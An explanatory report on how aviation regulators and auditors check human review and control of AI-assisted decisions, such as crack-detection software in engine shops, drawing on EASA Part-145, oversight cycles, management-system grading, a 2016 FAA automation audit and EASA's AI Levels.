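# Auditing AI-assisted decisions in safety-regulated industries: how human review and control are checked

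## What an audit of an AI-assisted decision has to establish

In an AI-assisted decision, a machine supplies information, a recommendation or a proposed action, while a person is supposed to remain responsible for the result. Such decisions are now made in many safety-regulated industries, including aviation, drug manufacture, nuclear power and road vehicles. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists assistance to pilots and air traffic controllers, predictive maintenance and safety data analysis among the uses that organisations are already exploring. An audit of an AI-assisted decision uses evidence to establish whether the person did the part that the arrangement depends on.

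A safety regulator is a public authority that decides who may do hazardous work and on what conditions. It issues certificates, checks that holders still meet the rules, and can suspend or revoke certificates when they don't. A European workshop that maintains airliners or their engines needs approval under rules known as Part-145. Under the part of those rules that begins with EASA's *145.A.75 Privileges of the organisation*, the workshop's certificate stays valid only while it complies and gives the authority access to its facilities, aircraft, records and data.

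The workshop does much of the checking itself. Part-145 requires it to run a compliance monitoring function, whose auditors report to the accountable manager, normally the chief executive. The auditors may not audit work they are responsible for. When they conclude that the workshop does not meet a requirement, they record a finding, and the workshop must correct the problem.

### How a conventional audit works

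EASA's *Annex II to ED Decision 2022/011/R* (2022), which contains guidance on Part-145, defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far an organisation complies with requirements. *Audit*, from the European Union's railway agency (ERA), uses nearly the same definition, taken from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management. An inspection is narrower and can be part of an audit. Someone examines a particular thing, measures it if necessary, and judges whether it conforms.

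A workshop must meet the regulation and follow its own manual, which turns the regulation into procedures. Under EASA's model audit plan, the auditor checks for each topic that the manual contains a procedure for the requirement and that staff in the area follow it. The auditor also looks for shop-floor practices that no procedure describes.

Once a year, for each product line, the auditor also samples a real job while it is under way. This "product audit" covers the maintenance data, the workplace, the standard of inspection, the completed work cards, the tools and materials, and the authorisation of the person doing the work. Some audits should be unannounced, and some should take place at night if the workshop works at night. A conventional audit therefore includes direct observation of work, but only of a small sample. In EASA's example, a workshop approved for aircraft, engines, brakes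 and autopilots would normally need at least four product audits a year. For most of the other engines that pass through the workshop, the auditor has only the records.

The sign-off is the most important record here. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), whose maintenance rules descend from the European ones, defines it in *GM 145.A.48 Performance of maintenance* as a statement by an authorised person that a task, or a group of tasks, has been correctly performed. Under the CAA's *AMC 145.A.48(c) Performance of maintenance*, procedures should specify that staff sign off a task only after completing it. A sign-off covers one step in the work, and the aircraft also needs a certificate of release to service before it flies. Under *145.A.50 Certification of maintenance*, certifying staff issue that certificate after verifying that the workshop has properly carried out all the maintenance ordered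 and that there are no known non-compliances that endanger flight safety.

### The turbine blades

Suppose an engine shop uses a borescope, a thin camera probe, to take one photograph of each of the 80 turbine blades inside an assembled engine. Software marks possible cracks in the images and produces a report. A licensed engineer is supposed to look at the images, decide whether the blades are fit for service, and sign the inspection.

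The shop and its numbers are invented, but equipment of this kind exists. GE Aerospace (2025) announced that it was supplying an AI-enabled blade inspection tool to more than a dozen of its own repair shops and customers. Technicians photograph the blades, and the AI guides them on which images to review. The company said the tool had already halved inspection times on another engine, where technicians had used it for about three years. GE Aerospace also supplied inspection videos for a separate project with the borescope maker Waygate Technologies, and these yielded thousands of images for training a defect-recognition model.

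In its March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA examined a case similar to the example, in which software analyses infrared images of aircraft structure, highlights suspect areas and gives the type and severity of any damage. The inspector then decides whether the structure is free of defects, has only allowable damage, or needs a deeper inspection or a repair. EASA classed the system as AI Level 1B, the level for tools that support a person's decision, and left both the final decision and the sign-off with the human. It expected the software to make inspections more consistent, because a lot of maintenance happens at night and people's attention varies over the day. It also noted a risk of over-reliance, or automation bias, in which an inspector who has great confidence in the software may check less thoroughly where it shows no defect. Many of these inspections exist to find damage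 before it grows to a critical size, so a missed defect can be serious. EASA observed that organisations already have safety management systems, their formal processes for finding and controlling hazards, to deal with such human factors. These can help, but only once somebody has noticed the problem, and over-reliance is easy to overlook.

An engineer can sign off an inspection without opening the images and still leave a file in which every entry matches the procedure. At four in the morning, for example, the engineer might see that the first page of the software's report lists no cracks, and sign. An auditor who pulls the file a month later will find the right task on the work card, the images and report attached, and a signature from someone with a valid authorisation, timed after the software finished.

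Even without machine learning, an inspector could sign for a borescope inspection they had not done, but they had to leave the results blank or make them up. The software produces a full set of results for every blade whether or not anyone reads them, so the file can look complete even when the inspector has skipped the job.

Whether the sign-off is false depends on what the procedure told the engineer to do. If it said to examine every image, the engineer has signed an untrue statement, and the auditor has a finding if there is a way to prove it. If it said only to review the software's report and sign, reading the first page may well comply. The weakness is then in the procedure, and an auditor who only compares the record with the procedure will miss it. The release certificate adds little protection, since a crack in an image that nobody opened is not a known non-compliance.

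### Four questions behind one signature

An auditor who wants to know what the signature is worth has to ask four things:

- Did the engineer complete the procedure?
- Did the engineer review this particular output, thoroughly enough that an error could have come to light?
- Could the engineer have decided otherwise than the software, in time, and made that decision take effect?
- Was the decision right?

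The second question is about human review and the third is about human control. They are easy to confuse with each other and with the other two, so it helps to vary the example so that only one thing is wrong each time.

The engineer at four in the morning worked under the procedure that requires only a review of the report. The engineer followed it as written and was free to reject the engine or order new images. If all 80 blades are in fact sound, the engineer also passed a good engine, yet no real review took place.

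Now suppose the engineer studies all 80 images and correctly agrees with the software that there are no cracks. But the software had already sent its result to the engine's permanent record, and the engineer's screen has only one button, marked "confirm". The engineer reviewed the result but had no control over it, and nobody noticed because nobody disagreed. Control depends on what would have happened if the engineer had objected, and the engineer's agreement provides no evidence about that either way.

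In another version, the engineer examines the images with plenty of time and full authority to reject the engine, but mistakes a hairline crack on blade 41 for a streak of soot. The decision is wrong even though the procedure, the review and the control are all in order. People can miss things they have looked at, so an auditor can't conclude from a missed crack alone that the engineer was inattentive.

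In the last case, the engineer signs the work card before starting the inspection, then finds a crack that the software missed and has the blade replaced. The auditor has a legitimate finding because the sign-off should have followed the work, even though everything that affects the engine's safety went well.

A conventional audit that looked only at the file would probably catch the early signature and miss the other three failures. Missing them also affects the remedy, because different failures need different fixes. After a finding, the rules EASA publishes require the workshop to identify root causes and contributing factors, and the guidance warns against quick fixes that treat only the symptoms. An engineer who skips the images may need more time or fewer engines per shift. A screen that offers only "confirm" needs a redesign rather than more training. If a crack looks like soot, the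 engineer may need better lighting or a second set of images.

Results are a poor substitute for the middle two questions when the software is usually right. If it gives a wrong answer for one engine in 200, an engineer who signs every report unread will be right 199 times out of 200, and a small shop could go a year or more without an error that distinguishes this engineer from a careful one. The review is needed to catch the one wrong answer. It may also be part of the case for using the software at all. EASA suggests that a tool may not need qualification, meaning formal evidence that users can rely on it for a stated task, if its outputs are fully and independently verified. If that verification is the engineer's job and the engineer doesn't read the report, the tool has been neither qualified nor verified.

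### What auditors and authorities have been told to ask

Bentley (2026), who heads the training company Sofema Aviation, argues that auditors should do more than check what was done. If a machine decided that a task should be done, they should investigate how it decided and "whether the human remained in control of that decision". The article suggests checking the override log, which records when technicians rejected the machine's recommendation and why. It also suggests checking that training records show staff have learned how to challenge the machine, and watching for signs that staff have become "passive observers" who trust it too much.

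This is one training company's view, in an article that also promotes a free class for auditors, and its account of the law needs correcting. Bentley says the European Union will enforce the full duties for high-risk systems under the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, from August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, an amending law has moved those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. For aviation, the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that future aviation rules take account of its high-risk requirements, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*. Bentley calls EASA's draft of such rules, NPA 2025-07, forthcoming, but EASA had already published it in November 2025. EASA presents the draft as a proposal, so it does not yet prohibit anything, including "black box" software.

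The advice to auditors does not depend on those dates, and most of it is sensible, but its central phrase is imprecise. The engineer who signed at four in the morning could have rejected the engine at any moment, and so "remained in control" on a strict reading without having looked at any of the blades. Bentley's remark about passive observers describes that failure more closely.

In a September 2026 paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors general, EASA suggested its own questions for aviation authorities to use. It offered them as lines of enquiry for early discussions with applicants and regulated organisations, and did not ask anyone to copy the European model. The right-hand column below applies the questions to the engine shop.

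| Area | What EASA suggests asking | In the engine shop |
|---|---|---|
| Intended function and context | What task does the system support, and what decision may it influence? What are its limits, and what should nobody use it for? | Which engine types and which kinds of damage does the software cover? |
| Safety impact | What risk does the system introduce? Does the validation evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | What happens if it misses a crack? Did the tests include dirty or badly lit blades? |
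| AI assurance | How did the developer select, label and protect the data? How does it verify the model? | Who decided which training images showed cracks? |
| Human role | How do alerts, explanations, override and training work? Is the expected role realistic? Who is responsible under advanced automation? | Can one engineer examine 80 images in the time allowed, and reject the result? |
| Operational monitoring | How does the organisation detect degradation, data drift, misuse and unexpected behaviour? | Would anyone notice if a new camera made the software worse? |
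| Authority capability and access | What expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence does the authority need? | Can an inspector find out which images the engineer opened? |

In the same paper, EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", where the loop is the path from the machine's output to its effect. It asks for the human to have a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. EASA and Bentley agree that a person's presence proves very little.

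They differ in what they examine and when. Bentley's auditor looks for evidence of what people did after the decision has been made. EASA's questions mostly concern the system and the role designed around it, and an authority can ask them before anyone has signed anything. The question about whether the role is realistic is probably the most useful, because simple arithmetic can sometimes answer it. If the shop allows ten minutes for 80 images, the engineer has seven and a half seconds for each and no time to write up a doubt. An authority can work this out beforehand, whereas signed work cards would not show how little time the engineer had for review.

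But a realistic role only makes a review possible. Neither list includes a direct question about whether a given engineer examined a given output on a given night. EASA's question about audit access comes closest, and Part-145 already requires the workshop to open its records and data to the authority. If the software never logged which images the engineer opened, the workshop can comply fully and still have no record that the engineer examined them.

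## Performance-based oversight: how regulators choose what to check and act on what they find

To find out whether an engineer opened the images, an inspector has to be in the right workshop and ask about the right task. An aviation authority cannot examine every task in every workshop. Under performance-based oversight, it chooses what to check based on each organisation's risks and safety results, while still checking compliance with the written rules. Inspectors may visit a workshop less often if it manages its hazards well, and they give more attention to one whose record is worsening.

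The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets the international minimum in Annex 19, its standards on safety management. From 26 November 2026, a revision in ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) requires states to give priority to areas of greater safety concern when they plan surveillance. States must also periodically assess the safety management system (SMS) of each airline, air traffic service or maintenance organisation required to have one, and monitor the organisation's safety performance. ICAO previously only recommended risk-based priorities and reviews of each organisation's performance. States may still depart from the requirements but must notify ICAO, so practice varies between countries.

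The European Union's Part-145 is more specific. It has one section for workshops and another for the authorities that oversee them. The authorities' section sets how long an oversight cycle may last, how inspectors grade their findings and how quickly a workshop must correct them. The UK CAA's *145.B.305 Oversight programme* sets the same oversight intervals for British workshops.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees individual airlines through certificate management teams and is still working out how performance-based oversight should operate. Gilbert, Lamont and Bell (2025), in *Aviation Safety Oversight Tools, Technologies, and Techniques*, surveyed possible methods for an FAA research programme called Future of Oversight. They concluded that the agency needs research to define safety indicators for its oversight as a whole, and a way to trace them to what individual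 inspectors do. The FAA sponsored the survey but has not adopted it as policy.

### Choosing where to look and how often

The European cycle starts with a risk profile. The authority considers the type of organisation, how complex its work is, what earlier audits found and what risks follow from these. For the engine shop, the profile might include the engine types, the amount of night work, any past findings and, if the authority knows about it, the new crack-detection software.

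An authority may not know that a workshop is using AI software. The workshop needs prior approval for some changes, but it can make others under a procedure that the authority has approved, which also covers how the workshop will notify them. The authority then reviews those changes as part of its normal oversight. If the workshop thinks of the software as a routine purchase, an inspector may first hear of it at the next audit. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA advised authorities to begin by identifying where organisations already use AI in safety-related work. One of the UK CAA's two AI programmes for 2026/27 is a similar exercise, which maps uses of AI across the aviation sector and the new risks they bring so that the CAA can direct its regulatory work accordingly.

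The authority uses the profile to draw up a programme. In each cycle, it must carry out, as appropriate, management system assessments, process audits, product audits of a sample of the maintenance, and unannounced inspections. It must also meet the accountable manager. The length of the cycle depends on the workshop's record.

| Longest permitted cycle | What the workshop must have shown |
|---|---|
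| 24 months | Nothing beyond holding the approval. The authority may shorten the cycle if safety performance has declined. |
| 36 months | Over the previous 24 months, it identified hazards and managed risks effectively, kept full control over all changes, received no level 1 findings (the most serious kind) and completed every corrective action on time. |
| 48 months | All of the above, plus an effective system, approved by the authority, for continuously reporting its own safety performance and compliance. |

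These figures are the longest an authority may take to complete its whole programme, and it may visit more often. According to UK CAA's *AMC2 145.B.305(c) Oversight programme*, inspectors should audit all the applicable requirements within the cycle and carry out at least one audit on site. For companies that manage the airworthiness of aircraft, UK CAA's *AMC1 CAMO.B.305(d) Oversight programme* adds a focused inspection in every 12-month segment of a cycle longer than 24 months. By contrast, EASA's alternative arrangement for these companies can drop the guidance that no process should wait longer than one cycle for its next audit.

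So an engine shop with an excellent record could go nearly four years between the authority's audits of its blade inspections. That may be reasonable for a borescope procedure that seldom changes. But the developer could update the crack-detection software several times in that period, and engineers could gradually start to trust it too much.

### Grading the management system

Because the authority sees so little of the work directly, it puts much of its effort into judging whether the workshop can supervise itself. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* is a common method for this. EASA intends inspectors to use the results when adjusting the oversight cycle. It also warns that "being compliant" does not necessarily mean "being safe".

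Inspectors grade features of the management system, such as the safety policy or the allocation of responsibilities. According to the reference article *Management System Assessment Tool (MSAT)*, a feature is "present" if the organisation has documented it. EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017) defines the other grades. A feature is "suitable" if it fits the organisation's size, nature and complexity and the risk in its activity. It is "operating" if evidence shows that people use it and that it produces an output, and "effective" if evidence shows that it achieves the desired outcome and has a positive effect on safety.

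An EASA assessment form distinguishes between a safety policy that is operating and one that is effective. The policy is operating when the organisation has communicated it to all personnel and senior managers visibly promote it. For it to be effective, people across the organisation must know the policy and be able to describe their own obligations under it. An inspector can use emails and meeting records to check that the policy is operating, but has to talk to staff to check that it is effective.

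The same scale works for a safeguard such as the engineer's review of the crack-detection software. The evidence might look like this:

| Grade | Evidence that would earn it in the engine shop |
|---|---|
| Present | The manual tells the engineer to examine all 80 images as well as the software's report, and gives the engineer authority to reject the software's result. |
| Suitable | The shop has timed the task with experienced engineers and allows enough time for it, including on night shifts. The screen lets the engineer mark a crack that the software missed. |
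| Operating | Records from a sample of engines show that engineers opened the images and wrote down their own conclusions. An inspector who watches a real inspection sees the same thing happen. |
| Effective | When the software misses a crack, engineers usually find it. The shop can show this from confirmed errors or from a test with known cracks. |

The shop in the example of the engineer at four in the morning would not earn even the first grade, "present", because its procedure asked only for a review of the report. If the shop corrected its manual, it could earn that grade and still allow ten minutes for the job. EASA provides no standard description of "suitable" because what is suitable depends on the organisation. The organisation must decide and justify its decision, and the authority then assesses the justification. An inspector can therefore ask the shop how it arrived at ten minutes.

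The step from operating to effective is the hardest to prove. An engineer who clicks through 80 images in three minutes has opened all of them, and unless the log records times, it will look much like a careful engineer's. If the software made no known errors last year and the shop hasn't tested its engineers with known cracks, the inspector should conclude only that the review is operating.

EASA requires an SMS to be only "present" and "suitable" at initial implementation, according to its presentation on introducing SMS under Part-145 and other rules. This makes sense for a system that nobody has used yet, but an approval granted at that stage is weak evidence of what engineers later do. Under the UK CAA's evaluation tool (2023), the organisation first grades itself and explains how it achieves each item, and the authority then completes its part of the form. Even if every item is at least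 "operating", the CAA does not give an element of the SMS the top grade, "effective", unless it achieves the overall result described in the tool.

Gilbert and colleagues noticed a related limitation in audits of the regulators themselves. Those audits also use maturity scales, and mostly measure how far an authority has implemented its oversight system. Gilbert and colleagues want research into whether particular oversight decisions reduce risk, which a high implementation score doesn't show.

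### From a finding to a correction

When a European authority discovers that a workshop has breached the regulations, its own procedures or the terms of its certificate, it issues a finding in writing. A level 1 finding is for a significant breach that lowers safety or seriously endangers flight safety. The category also includes some conduct that would undermine oversight itself:

- refusing the authority access to the workshop during normal hours after two written requests
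- using falsified documents to obtain or keep the certificate
- malpractice or fraudulent use of the certificate
- having no accountable manager

After a level 1 finding, the authority must immediately prohibit or limit the activities involved. It may also suspend or revoke the certificate, depending on how serious the problem is. The UK CAA's *ARO.GEN.350 Findings and corrective actions* has a very similar definition for airlines.

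Every other breach is a level 2 finding. The authority sets a deadline for correcting it, initially no more than three months from the written notice. It can extend the deadline if it has agreed a corrective action plan with the workshop. If the workshop fails to submit an acceptable plan, or doesn't carry it out in time, the authority must raise the finding to level 1.

Suppose the manual requires engineers to examine every image, and an inspector finds from the software's log that they didn't open half the images for 11 engines. This is at least a level 2 finding. If those engines may be flying with cracks nobody looked for, the inspector has good grounds to make it level 1. If the engineers knowingly signed off false records, that could amount to malpractice.

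The inspector is in a weaker position if the manual requires only that engineers review the software's report, because engineers who did so have complied. The authority can still issue an "observation", which European rules allow when inspectors have assessed an item's performance as ineffective or when the item could lead to a breach later. The authority must record the observation and send it to the workshop in writing. However, the rule on findings sets no deadline for acting on an observation and provides no escalation, so the authority may respond more mildly to a review that cannot catch errors than to a missing signature.

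An inspector may be able to get around this by looking at whether the shop has tested its safeguard, since a failure to test is easier to prove than one engineer's inattention. ICAO's SMS framework requires an organisation to have a means of validating the effectiveness of its risk controls. If the shop's risk assessment relies on the engineer to catch cracks that the software misses, and nobody at the shop has ever checked whether engineers do so, the inspector can look for a breach of the national rule that implements this requirement.

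The authority also has to judge whether the proposed correction is enough. Emailing the engineers a reminder would not be enough if they skipped the images for lack of time. A better plan would increase the time allowance and give the inspector a fresh sample of inspections before the finding is closed. The meeting with the accountable manager helps here because the chief executive, unlike the engineers, can pay for the extra time.

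### An early case: pilots and flight-deck automation

Regulators had trouble judging human supervision of machines well before current AI systems. In July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 crashed short of a runway in San Francisco. Accident investigators found that the crew did not properly understand the aircraft's automation and failed to monitor its airspeed. Members of Congress asked the US Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the department's agencies, to examine how the FAA oversaw pilots' training for automated flight.

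*Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016) draws on visits to nine airlines, chosen at random from 81, and to the FAA offices that oversaw them. Auditors reviewed 19 plans for initial simulator training and interviewed managers, inspectors and, at eight of the airlines, pilots.

The FAA had many rules to check against. It set minimum altitudes for using the autopilot, required airlines to get authorisation for certain advanced procedures, and required pilots to be trained, tested and proficient on their aircraft. Its testing standards also covered monitoring, but only of certain items during take-off and approach, such as engine settings and the status of navigation equipment.

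FAA inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess whether a pilot was monitoring the aircraft, beyond listening for call-outs, which are spoken statements that a pilot has taken an action or noticed a condition. Call-outs are good practice, but a pilot can make them out of habit. Industry experts suggested more direct tests, such as measuring whether pilots detect a change in the autopilot settings or a deviation from the flight path. Only 5 of the 19 training plans specifically mentioned pilot monitoring. Eight of the nine airlines covered it through training in teamwork and decision-making, which the DOT Office of Inspector General considered an inadequate substitute.

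The FAA also could not tell how often pilots flew by hand. Senior officials estimated that airline pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the figure. Only two of the nine airlines analysed their own data on autopilot use. Two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions, and none of the initial simulator programmes specified how long pilots had to fly by hand. A pilot who conducted official evaluations for the FAA said most candidates "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" to avoid mistakes. The FAA had urged airlines in January 2013 to provide more opportunities for manual flying, but had not determined whether they did.

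Pilots' own accounts were not a reliable substitute for this evidence. The auditors cited a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which 80 percent of 30 experienced airline pilots said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. When the researchers tested the group on manoeuvres with basic instruments, the pilots' combined scores fell below the FAA's standard.

The audit showed that the FAA had no good way to find out how well pilots at these nine airlines monitored. The agency could confirm that an airline had a training programme and that its pilots had passed, which is roughly "present" and part of "operating" on EASA's scale. The audit did not prove that the pilots monitored badly, and a training plan can teach monitoring without using the word.

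The auditors recommended that the FAA define measures for training and evaluating pilots' monitoring, and develop standards for judging whether pilots had enough opportunity to practise manual flying. The FAA accepted the first recommendation only in part. It rejected metrics as the basis for training, but said it would issue guidance on monitoring duties by the end of January 2017. In response to the second, it cited a 2013 rule that gave airlines until 2019 to add training in hand-flown arrivals and departures, slow flight and recovery from stalls. The inspector general replied that a description of duties would not show how well pilots performed them, and that the FAA had not explained how it knew the extra training would be enough. Both recommendations were still unresolved when the audit was published.

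### Late indicators, scarce expertise and company data

One objection to performance-based oversight is that safety results arrive too late. An engine shop can go two years with no serious findings and a perfect record of corrective action while its engineers gradually stop looking at the images. It might then qualify for a longer oversight cycle just as its main protection against software errors is disappearing. Serious outcomes are also rare, so the absence of accidents at a single shop is weak evidence that it is safe.

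Defenders of performance-based oversight can reply that it doesn't have to wait for accidents. Gilbert and colleagues recommend leading indicators, which are measures that change before harm occurs, such as a fall in the time engineers spend on each image. ICAO's revised annex also lets states supplement their indicators with qualitative evidence. These measures help, but engineers who know the authority counts opened images can open them all without studying them. Gilbert and colleagues also propose identifying riskier changes in advance so that inspectors can examine them first. This seems better for AI, because the authority can treat the software's introduction, or a major update, as a reason to visit early.

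A second difficulty is competence. European authorities must have enough qualified staff and give them initial and recurrent training, and ICAO now requires states to use a method to calculate how many staff they need. Neither rule requires knowledge of machine learning. EASA suggests that authorities form a group with expertise in safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors, and decide what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. European authorities can also delegate oversight tasks to outside bodies called qualified entities, if they assess those bodies and include the delegated work in their internal audits. In *CAA's Response to Emerging AI-Enabled Automation* (2024), the UK CAA proposed a central AI hub to provide expertise across the authority, with the first parts to be set up in 2025/26.

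The shortage matters less for some questions. An inspector needs specialist help to judge whether the crack-detection model learned from suitable images, but someone who knows engine inspection can judge whether the time allowed is realistic and can ask an engineer to demonstrate how to reject the software's result. In 2016 the FAA had difficulty judging pilots' attention, and knowing more about how autopilots work would not have solved that problem.

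The third objection is that authorities depend on information from the companies they oversee. Under the UK CAA's *AMC1 ARO.GEN.305(c) Oversight programme*, which concerns airlines, inspectors should consider the organisation's hazard and risk assessments when they plan audits. The 48-month European cycle relies even more on self-reporting. If a company has never identified over-reliance on software as a hazard, its reports may give the authority no reason to look for it.

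ICAO requires states to give their inspectors legal access to facilities, personnel and records, and in Europe a company that denies access to its workshop risks a level 1 finding. Inspectors can arrive unannounced, select their own sample of engines, compare what a manager reports with what the night shift does, and ask for the original logs instead of a summary. But they cannot check information that the company never collected, as the FAA's auditors found at the seven airlines that did not analyse autopilot use. An authority that intends to rely on records of human review therefore has to settle, before the software goes into service, which records the company will keep.

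### When the regulator uses AI

Regulators have begun to use AI in their own decisions. An executive order of June 2025 gave the FAA 120 days to start deploying AI tools to speed up staff reviews of requests for exceptions to the rules on small drones. *When the AI on Your Drone Waiver Application Meets the AI*, a commentary by Evans in the trade publication Autonomy Global, reports that the agency uses both purpose-built AI tools that compare applications with set criteria and general ones that individual inspectors prompt themselves.

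An internal FAA notice, in effect since March 2025, forbids staff to cite AI output as direct evidence or authority for a decision and requires a person to review the output for validity, accuracy and completeness. Evans sees possible benefits in speed and consistency, particularly because many applications are only a sentence or two long and a tool could flag them on arrival. Evans also warns that a model trained on past approvals may favour similar applications, and that two inspectors may get different answers because they asked different questions. The tool may also misapply a regulation with no sign of uncertainty in its output. Evans does not report how often these problems occur.

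The UK CAA has tried AI tools for reviewing the evidence behind new drone operations. It is also testing whether AI can sort and label the tens of thousands of occurrence reports it receives each month. These labels could affect oversight even though they don't directly decide whether a company gains or loses an approval. Safety experts look for patterns in the labelled reports, so a consistent labelling error could hide a hazard from the people who decide where to send inspectors. In its 2024 strategy, the CAA accepted that it might eventually use AI to regulate AI, but did not expect to explore this at that stage.

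The official handling the case is the first to check the AI's work. European authorities must also have an internal audit process that reports its findings to senior management, and the inspector general can audit the FAA. EASA has advised authorities to include their own processes when they list where AI is used. But an internal auditor who finds only an official's signature under an AI-assisted assessment knows little about how the official reviewed it. The auditor would need to see what the official asked the tool, what the tool produced, and what the official checked or changed before deciding.

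## Who holds authority: EASA's AI Levels and the rules behind them

Before the crack-detection software goes into service, a workshop and its regulator can also settle which decisions the software will make and which the engineer will make. EASA describes that division with an AI Level, from 1A to 3B. The level depends on what the system does and how much authority the end user, the person who works with it in operation, keeps. EASA set out the levels in its March 2024 concept paper, where it also classed the infrared inspection software as 1B.

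### From four functions to six levels

The scheme builds on a 2000 paper on how people work with automation, by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens. They divided a task into four functions that roughly match stages of human thought: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing between alternatives and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each function to a different degree. In the engine shop, the camera and software do much of the acquiring and analysing, while the engineer chooses and acts.

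A later research project, HARVIS, separated systems that support a person's action from systems that act automatically. EASA adopted this distinction and then divided automatic operation according to what the person can still do about it. It defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from the other member of the pair. There are four kinds of automatic operation:

- **Directed:** the end user can cross-check every decision the system makes and intervene in every action. The user has full authority.
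- **Supervised:** the system makes some decisions and takes some actions in relative independence. The user monitors it, can intervene in every action, and shares with it a common picture of the situation. The user has partial authority.
- **Safeguarded:** the user oversees the operation and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it. The user's authority is limited and depends on an alert.
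- **Non-supervised:** no end user takes part, so nobody can override the system.

The first three columns below follow EASA's classification. The last turns each level into something an auditor could look for.

| AI Level | What the system does | End user's authority | What an auditor should find in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A: human augmentation | Helps the user acquire or analyse information | Full | The user can reach the underlying data and draws the conclusion. |
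| 1B: human assistance | Helps the user choose between courses of action | Full | The user can reject or change the recommendation, and it has no effect until the user decides. |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out actions automatically, and may make the decisions, under the user's direction | Full | The user can see what the system is about to do and can stop it in time. |
| 2B: collaboration | Makes and carries out decisions under supervision, and reallocates tasks with the user as conditions change | Partial | At any moment the user knows who has which task, and can intervene in the system's. |
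| 3A: safeguarded automation | Makes and carries out decisions, with the user as a safeguard | Limited, upon alerting | Alerts come early enough for a user who was not following events to understand them and act. |
| 3B: non-supervised automation | Makes and carries out decisions alone | None (EASA writes "not applicable") | There is no operator's review to check, so the evidence has to come from design, testing and monitoring. |

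In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA also listed a Level 0 for AI that gathers and analyses information but has no direct contact with an end user and no link to a decision. An auditor should check the second condition carefully. For example, software that ranks engines for inspection may never show engineers anything, but it affects which ones they inspect.

Aviation uses an assurance level, separate from the AI Level, that rises with the severity of the consequences a failure could have. The AI Level does not measure that severity, so a crack-detection tool at 1B could matter far more to safety than a 2A system that reorders gloves. EASA uses both scales to decide which of its objectives a developer has to meet. For now, it does not accept machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft.

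### Classifying the crack-detection software

The applicant, usually the system's developer, proposes an AI Level and has to justify it. EASA's main rule is to judge the high-level task that the person and the system perform together, rather than each small function separately. Suppose the software decides how to adjust the brightness of each photograph and does so alone. Nobody expected the engineer to supervise that function, so counting it would raise the system's level for no good reason.

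The rule has a weakness if the software also discards blurred photographs. This is another small function that need not change the level, but if the discarded photograph was the only one of blade 41, the engineer cannot review that blade. An auditor therefore needs to ask what the software does before the engineer's review begins, even where it need not affect the classification.

When several levels apply to one system, it takes the highest, based on everything it can do. If the software has a mode that passes clean blades automatically, the whole system takes that mode's level, even on shifts when the engineers decide every case themselves. The AI Level is fixed in this sense, unlike ordinary scales of automation, on which a system can move up or down between phases of a flight. If the applicant is in doubt between two levels, it should assume the higher one.

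A system is at Level 1B rather than 1A if it supports a choice. Software that only sharpens the images is at 1A, while software that helps the engineer decide whether to accept or reject a blade is at 1B, because two alternatives are enough to count as a choice. EASA's own example is a system that suggests a radio frequency, which the pilot can confirm or amend.

**Between 1B and 2A,** the question is whether the system acts automatically. Consider three versions of the shop's software:

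- It marks a possible crack and recommends rejecting the blade. The engineer decides and makes the entry in the engine's record. This is 1B.
- It passes every blade without a mark and makes the entry itself, while the engineer watches and can stop or reverse it. This is 2A. EASA compares it to an automatic landing, where the system decides to continue and the pilot can still abandon the approach.
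- The engineer decides to reject a blade, and the software then quarantines the engine, orders the part and reschedules the job. This can also be 2A, although a person made the decision, because the system carries out a course of action automatically.

The concept paper is inconsistent about cases like the third version. In one place, EASA says Level 1 leaves all actions to the end user. In a note, it allows some automatic action at Level 1, depending on the planned operation, and says this is irrelevant to the classification. A developer could cite the note to keep the third version at 1B. The rule about doubt points to 2A, which is the safer reading because an engineer who changes their mind needs a way to stop the order.

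**Levels 2A and 2B** differ in whether the division of labour can change during the work. At both levels, the designer fixes the full set of tasks the system may take on. At 2A, the designer also fixes in advance who does what and when. At 2B, the person and the system work towards a shared goal and can redistribute the tasks in real time, which requires them to communicate.

EASA's example of 2B is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft that flies with a reduced crew. During a descent, the system might manage speed while the pilot manages attitude and trim. In EASA's account, the pilot does not interfere with the throttles while the system is managing speed. The pilot must still be able to intervene, but will have less reason to check each throttle movement than under 2A. An auditor would need to know whether the pilot or the system was controlling the throttles at the time before judging whether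 the pilot supervised them properly.

At Level 3A, the end user can still intervene in some of what the system does, but not all of it. EASA's example is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The boundary between 3A and 3B is, for now, whether an end user is present.

### A 1B tool whose advice is always accepted

Suppose the shop's software is correctly classed at 1B, and over a year engineers accept its result on all 300 engines they inspect. The software is still at 1B under EASA's rules, because the level describes its design and doesn't depend on how engineers use it.

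Two different kinds of shop could produce this record. In one, the engineers study every image and agree with the software because it was right each time. If the software is wrong for one engine in 200, and its errors are independent, it has about a 22 percent chance of being right 300 times in a row, so perfect agreement is not suspicious in itself. In the other shop, the engineers sign without looking. In practice, the software then makes the decision and the engineer's signature puts it into effect.

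The second shop's software went through approval as an advisory tool, but in use it is close to an automatic system. The objectives a developer has to meet depend partly on the AI Level. A developer who had said from the start that the software would decide most cases would have faced more questions about how an engineer could monitor and stop it.

EASA intends the level only as a consistent reference for all aviation domains. If an authority raised it whenever people stopped questioning a system, the level would vary between workshops and even between shifts, and a developer cannot design for a requirement that depends on staff fatigue at the customer's site. The drift towards automatic acceptance is a matter for monitoring and oversight once the system is in use.

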